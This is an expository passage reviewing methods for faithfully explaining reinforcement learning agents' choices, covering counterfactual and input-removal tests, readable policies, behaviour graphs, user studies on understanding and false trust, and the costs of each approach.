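A faithful explanation matches what determines the agent's choices. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) turns this into a test for language models, in which the explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do when the input changes slightly. For the key task, "it goes to the key because the key opens the door" should help people predict what the agent will do in rooms where the key or the wall colour has changed.

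Predictions in familiar situations are a much weaker test. Suppose wall colour matches the key's position in 95 of 100 test rooms. Someone who believes that the colour-following agent is going to the key will predict its first turn correctly in those 95 rooms, even though the explanation is wrong. Only the other five rooms, where the predictions fail, can show the error.

Stability is even weaker evidence. In their 2025 survey, Da Costa Cunha and colleagues trained an SCM alongside a policy and found that its explanations varied 82% less between similar states than random explanations did. But if a program always answered "because the key opens the door", its explanations would not vary at all, whatever the agent was doing.

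Better tests change the agent's inputs. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly remove the inputs identified as critical in an explanation and measure how far performance drops. They also remove the inputs identified as unimportant, which should make little difference. If hiding the key's position doesn't affect the colour-following agent but hiding the wall colour does, the explanation about the key is unfaithful.

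*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches for the smallest changes to a state that would change the agent's action. It queries the policy itself, so the result doesn't depend on how well a copy imitates the policy. For the colour-following agent, the search would find that repainting the walls is enough to change its action. The method needs states made up of separate variables, each with a limited set of values, but no one has to supply a causal graph.

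Changing an agent's actions can show which behaviour made it succeed or fail. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) adds random changes to a policy's actions, records the effect on total reward and learns a simple causal model that responds in a similar way. This can't show what led the agent to behave as it did. For example, forcing an agent to turn right shows the effect of turning right, but doesn't explain why the agent would have turned left.

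### Forcing the agent to use the graph

If a designer removes wall colour from the policy's inputs, people can be sure that the policy doesn't respond to colour directly. This explanation is faithful because the agent's design guarantees it. But it covers only what the agent ignores, and the policy may still respond to a carpet that matches the walls.

In a behaviour graph, an arrow from an input to the action means only that the policy may use that input. Suppose the policy receives three yes-or-no facts, namely whether the agent is at the door, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. These describe eight situations, so with six possible actions there are 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, ways to assign an action to each situation. If the policy also received the wall colour, with two possible colours, there would be 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion. The behaviour graph rules out nearly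 all of these, but it doesn't show which of the remaining 1.7 million policies the agent learned. One of them fetches the key and opens the door, and another drops the key whenever the agent reaches the door. A neural network limited to the permitted inputs can be as hard to interpret as one without restrictions.

A designer can make the rest visible by using a policy that people can read directly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 54 papers on policies with a readable form, such as rules or small decision trees, and 34 on training a readable copy of an opaque policy. For the key task, three rules would be enough: go to the goal if the door is open, go to the door and open it if you hold the key, and otherwise fetch the key. If the agent runs these rules, people can see its whole policy. People reading a copy also need to know where it differs from the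 agent's policy.

An environment graph can explain a choice faithfully if the agent plans with it. Causal PSRL computes the best policy for the model it samples in each episode, so the agent fetches the key because the model predicts that the key will open the door. That explanation is faithful even if the model is wrong about the lock and the door stays shut. Designers lose this link between graph and choice when they use the graph only to train a separate policy network, as Yu and colleagues do, or only to calculate bonuses.

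Action masks explain part of an agent's choice. Cai and colleagues mention interpretability as one benefit of giving agents causal knowledge. Their mask explains that an agent didn't repair a particular alarm because other active alarms came before it in the causal order, but not how the agent chose among the remaining repairs. The credit traces that da Costa Cunha and colleagues record for each factor in their card-game benchmark are also partial explanations. They describe how training adjusted the policy, but the policy may use the factors differently in a particular move.

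### Better understanding and misplaced trust

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) criticise research on explaining these agents for routinely skipping tests with people, or only asking people for their opinions. They recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation. In one of their tests, people say which change to the situation would make the agent act differently. This would expose the problem in the key task, because someone who had seen only the environment graph would answer "move the key", but the colour-following agent would still turn left. They warn that some explanations already contain the answer to this question, so a good score would show only that people can read the explanation.

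Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested whether explanations made without a causal graph help people work out why an agent failed. Their program generates a picture of what the world would have looked like just before the agent took the action the user wanted. The researchers made simulated robots fail to make coffee by moving, removing or blocking an object, and 70 people watched the failures. Each participant had to pick the right object and the right description of what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both.

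Participants who saw the generated pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw only the video and snapshots. The group with the pictures took about as long and reported less mental effort. The researchers had deliberately trained each robot in a single fixed layout, so the pictures tended to show the original kitchen, and participants could compare it with the altered one. It would be harder to explain a robot trained in many kitchens this way.

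The people who saw the pictures also reported more trust, although every robot they had watched had failed. That trust may have been justified, because they could now understand the failures, but a questionnaire can't show whether it was. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which people treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and relied on the system more, without judging the explanation's content.

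*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) directly measures false trust in language models, defined as the share of wrong answers among those that users judged to be correct. The rate was lowest when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer, but it was still 40.9%. In that condition, users accepted 57.3% of the answers, so about 23% of all answers were wrong but accepted.

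Explanations that gave only points in favour persuaded people of many more wrong answers. A causal chain from an action to a reward is similarly one-sided, since it lists what the action is good for. However, the percentages may not carry over from questions with a right answer to an agent's behaviour. Neither Madumal and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested people's trust with an agent that ignored the graph. To test this directly, researchers could show people the same environment graph for both agents in the key task and count how often they wrongly expect the colour-following agent to find the key after a repaint.

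### What each kind of explanation costs

A graph that people use only to explain an agent doesn't change the agent, so it doesn't reduce the reward. Restricting the policy's inputs reduces the return by however much those inputs contributed, which was about 23% of the return in the earlier example where wall colour showed which corner held the key.

| Kind of graph | Human effort | Extra computation | Lost reward | Evidence about trust |
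|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment graph drawn by hand (Madumal and colleagues) | Choosing the variables and drawing every arrow | Up to 3.3 seconds to fit the equations | None | No significant change in ratings |
| Environment graph learned during training (Yu and colleagues) | Choosing the variables | Repeated searches for arrows and five copies of the model | Little in four tasks | Not measured |
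| Graph fitted to a trained agent (Zhang and colleagues) | Choosing the variables | Replaying 200 episodes, then at most 0.5 seconds to build the graph | None | High ratings, with nothing to compare them with |
| Behaviour graph imposed on the policy | Deciding which inputs to allow, and why | Usually little | The value of the forbidden inputs | Not measured |

Human effort is the hardest requirement to compare, because none of these papers reports how many hours people spent on a graph. Even when the arrows are learned from data, people still have to choose the variables. Zhang and colleagues describe a four-stage procedure for this, in which experts propose variables separately, argue about them while looking at the same replays, vote, and then check that the program extracts what they meant. Votes count in proportion to confidence. If two experts accept a variable with confidence 0.9 and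 0.6 and a third rejects it with confidence 0.5, its score is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75, and it enters the graph if that score is above a preset threshold.

A behaviour graph also takes time to agree on, but its designers can explain why they want the agent to behave that way, which no amount of data about the agent reveals. If the robot ignores wall colour when colour would help it find the key, it does so because its designers forbade it to use colour, and people can ask them why.
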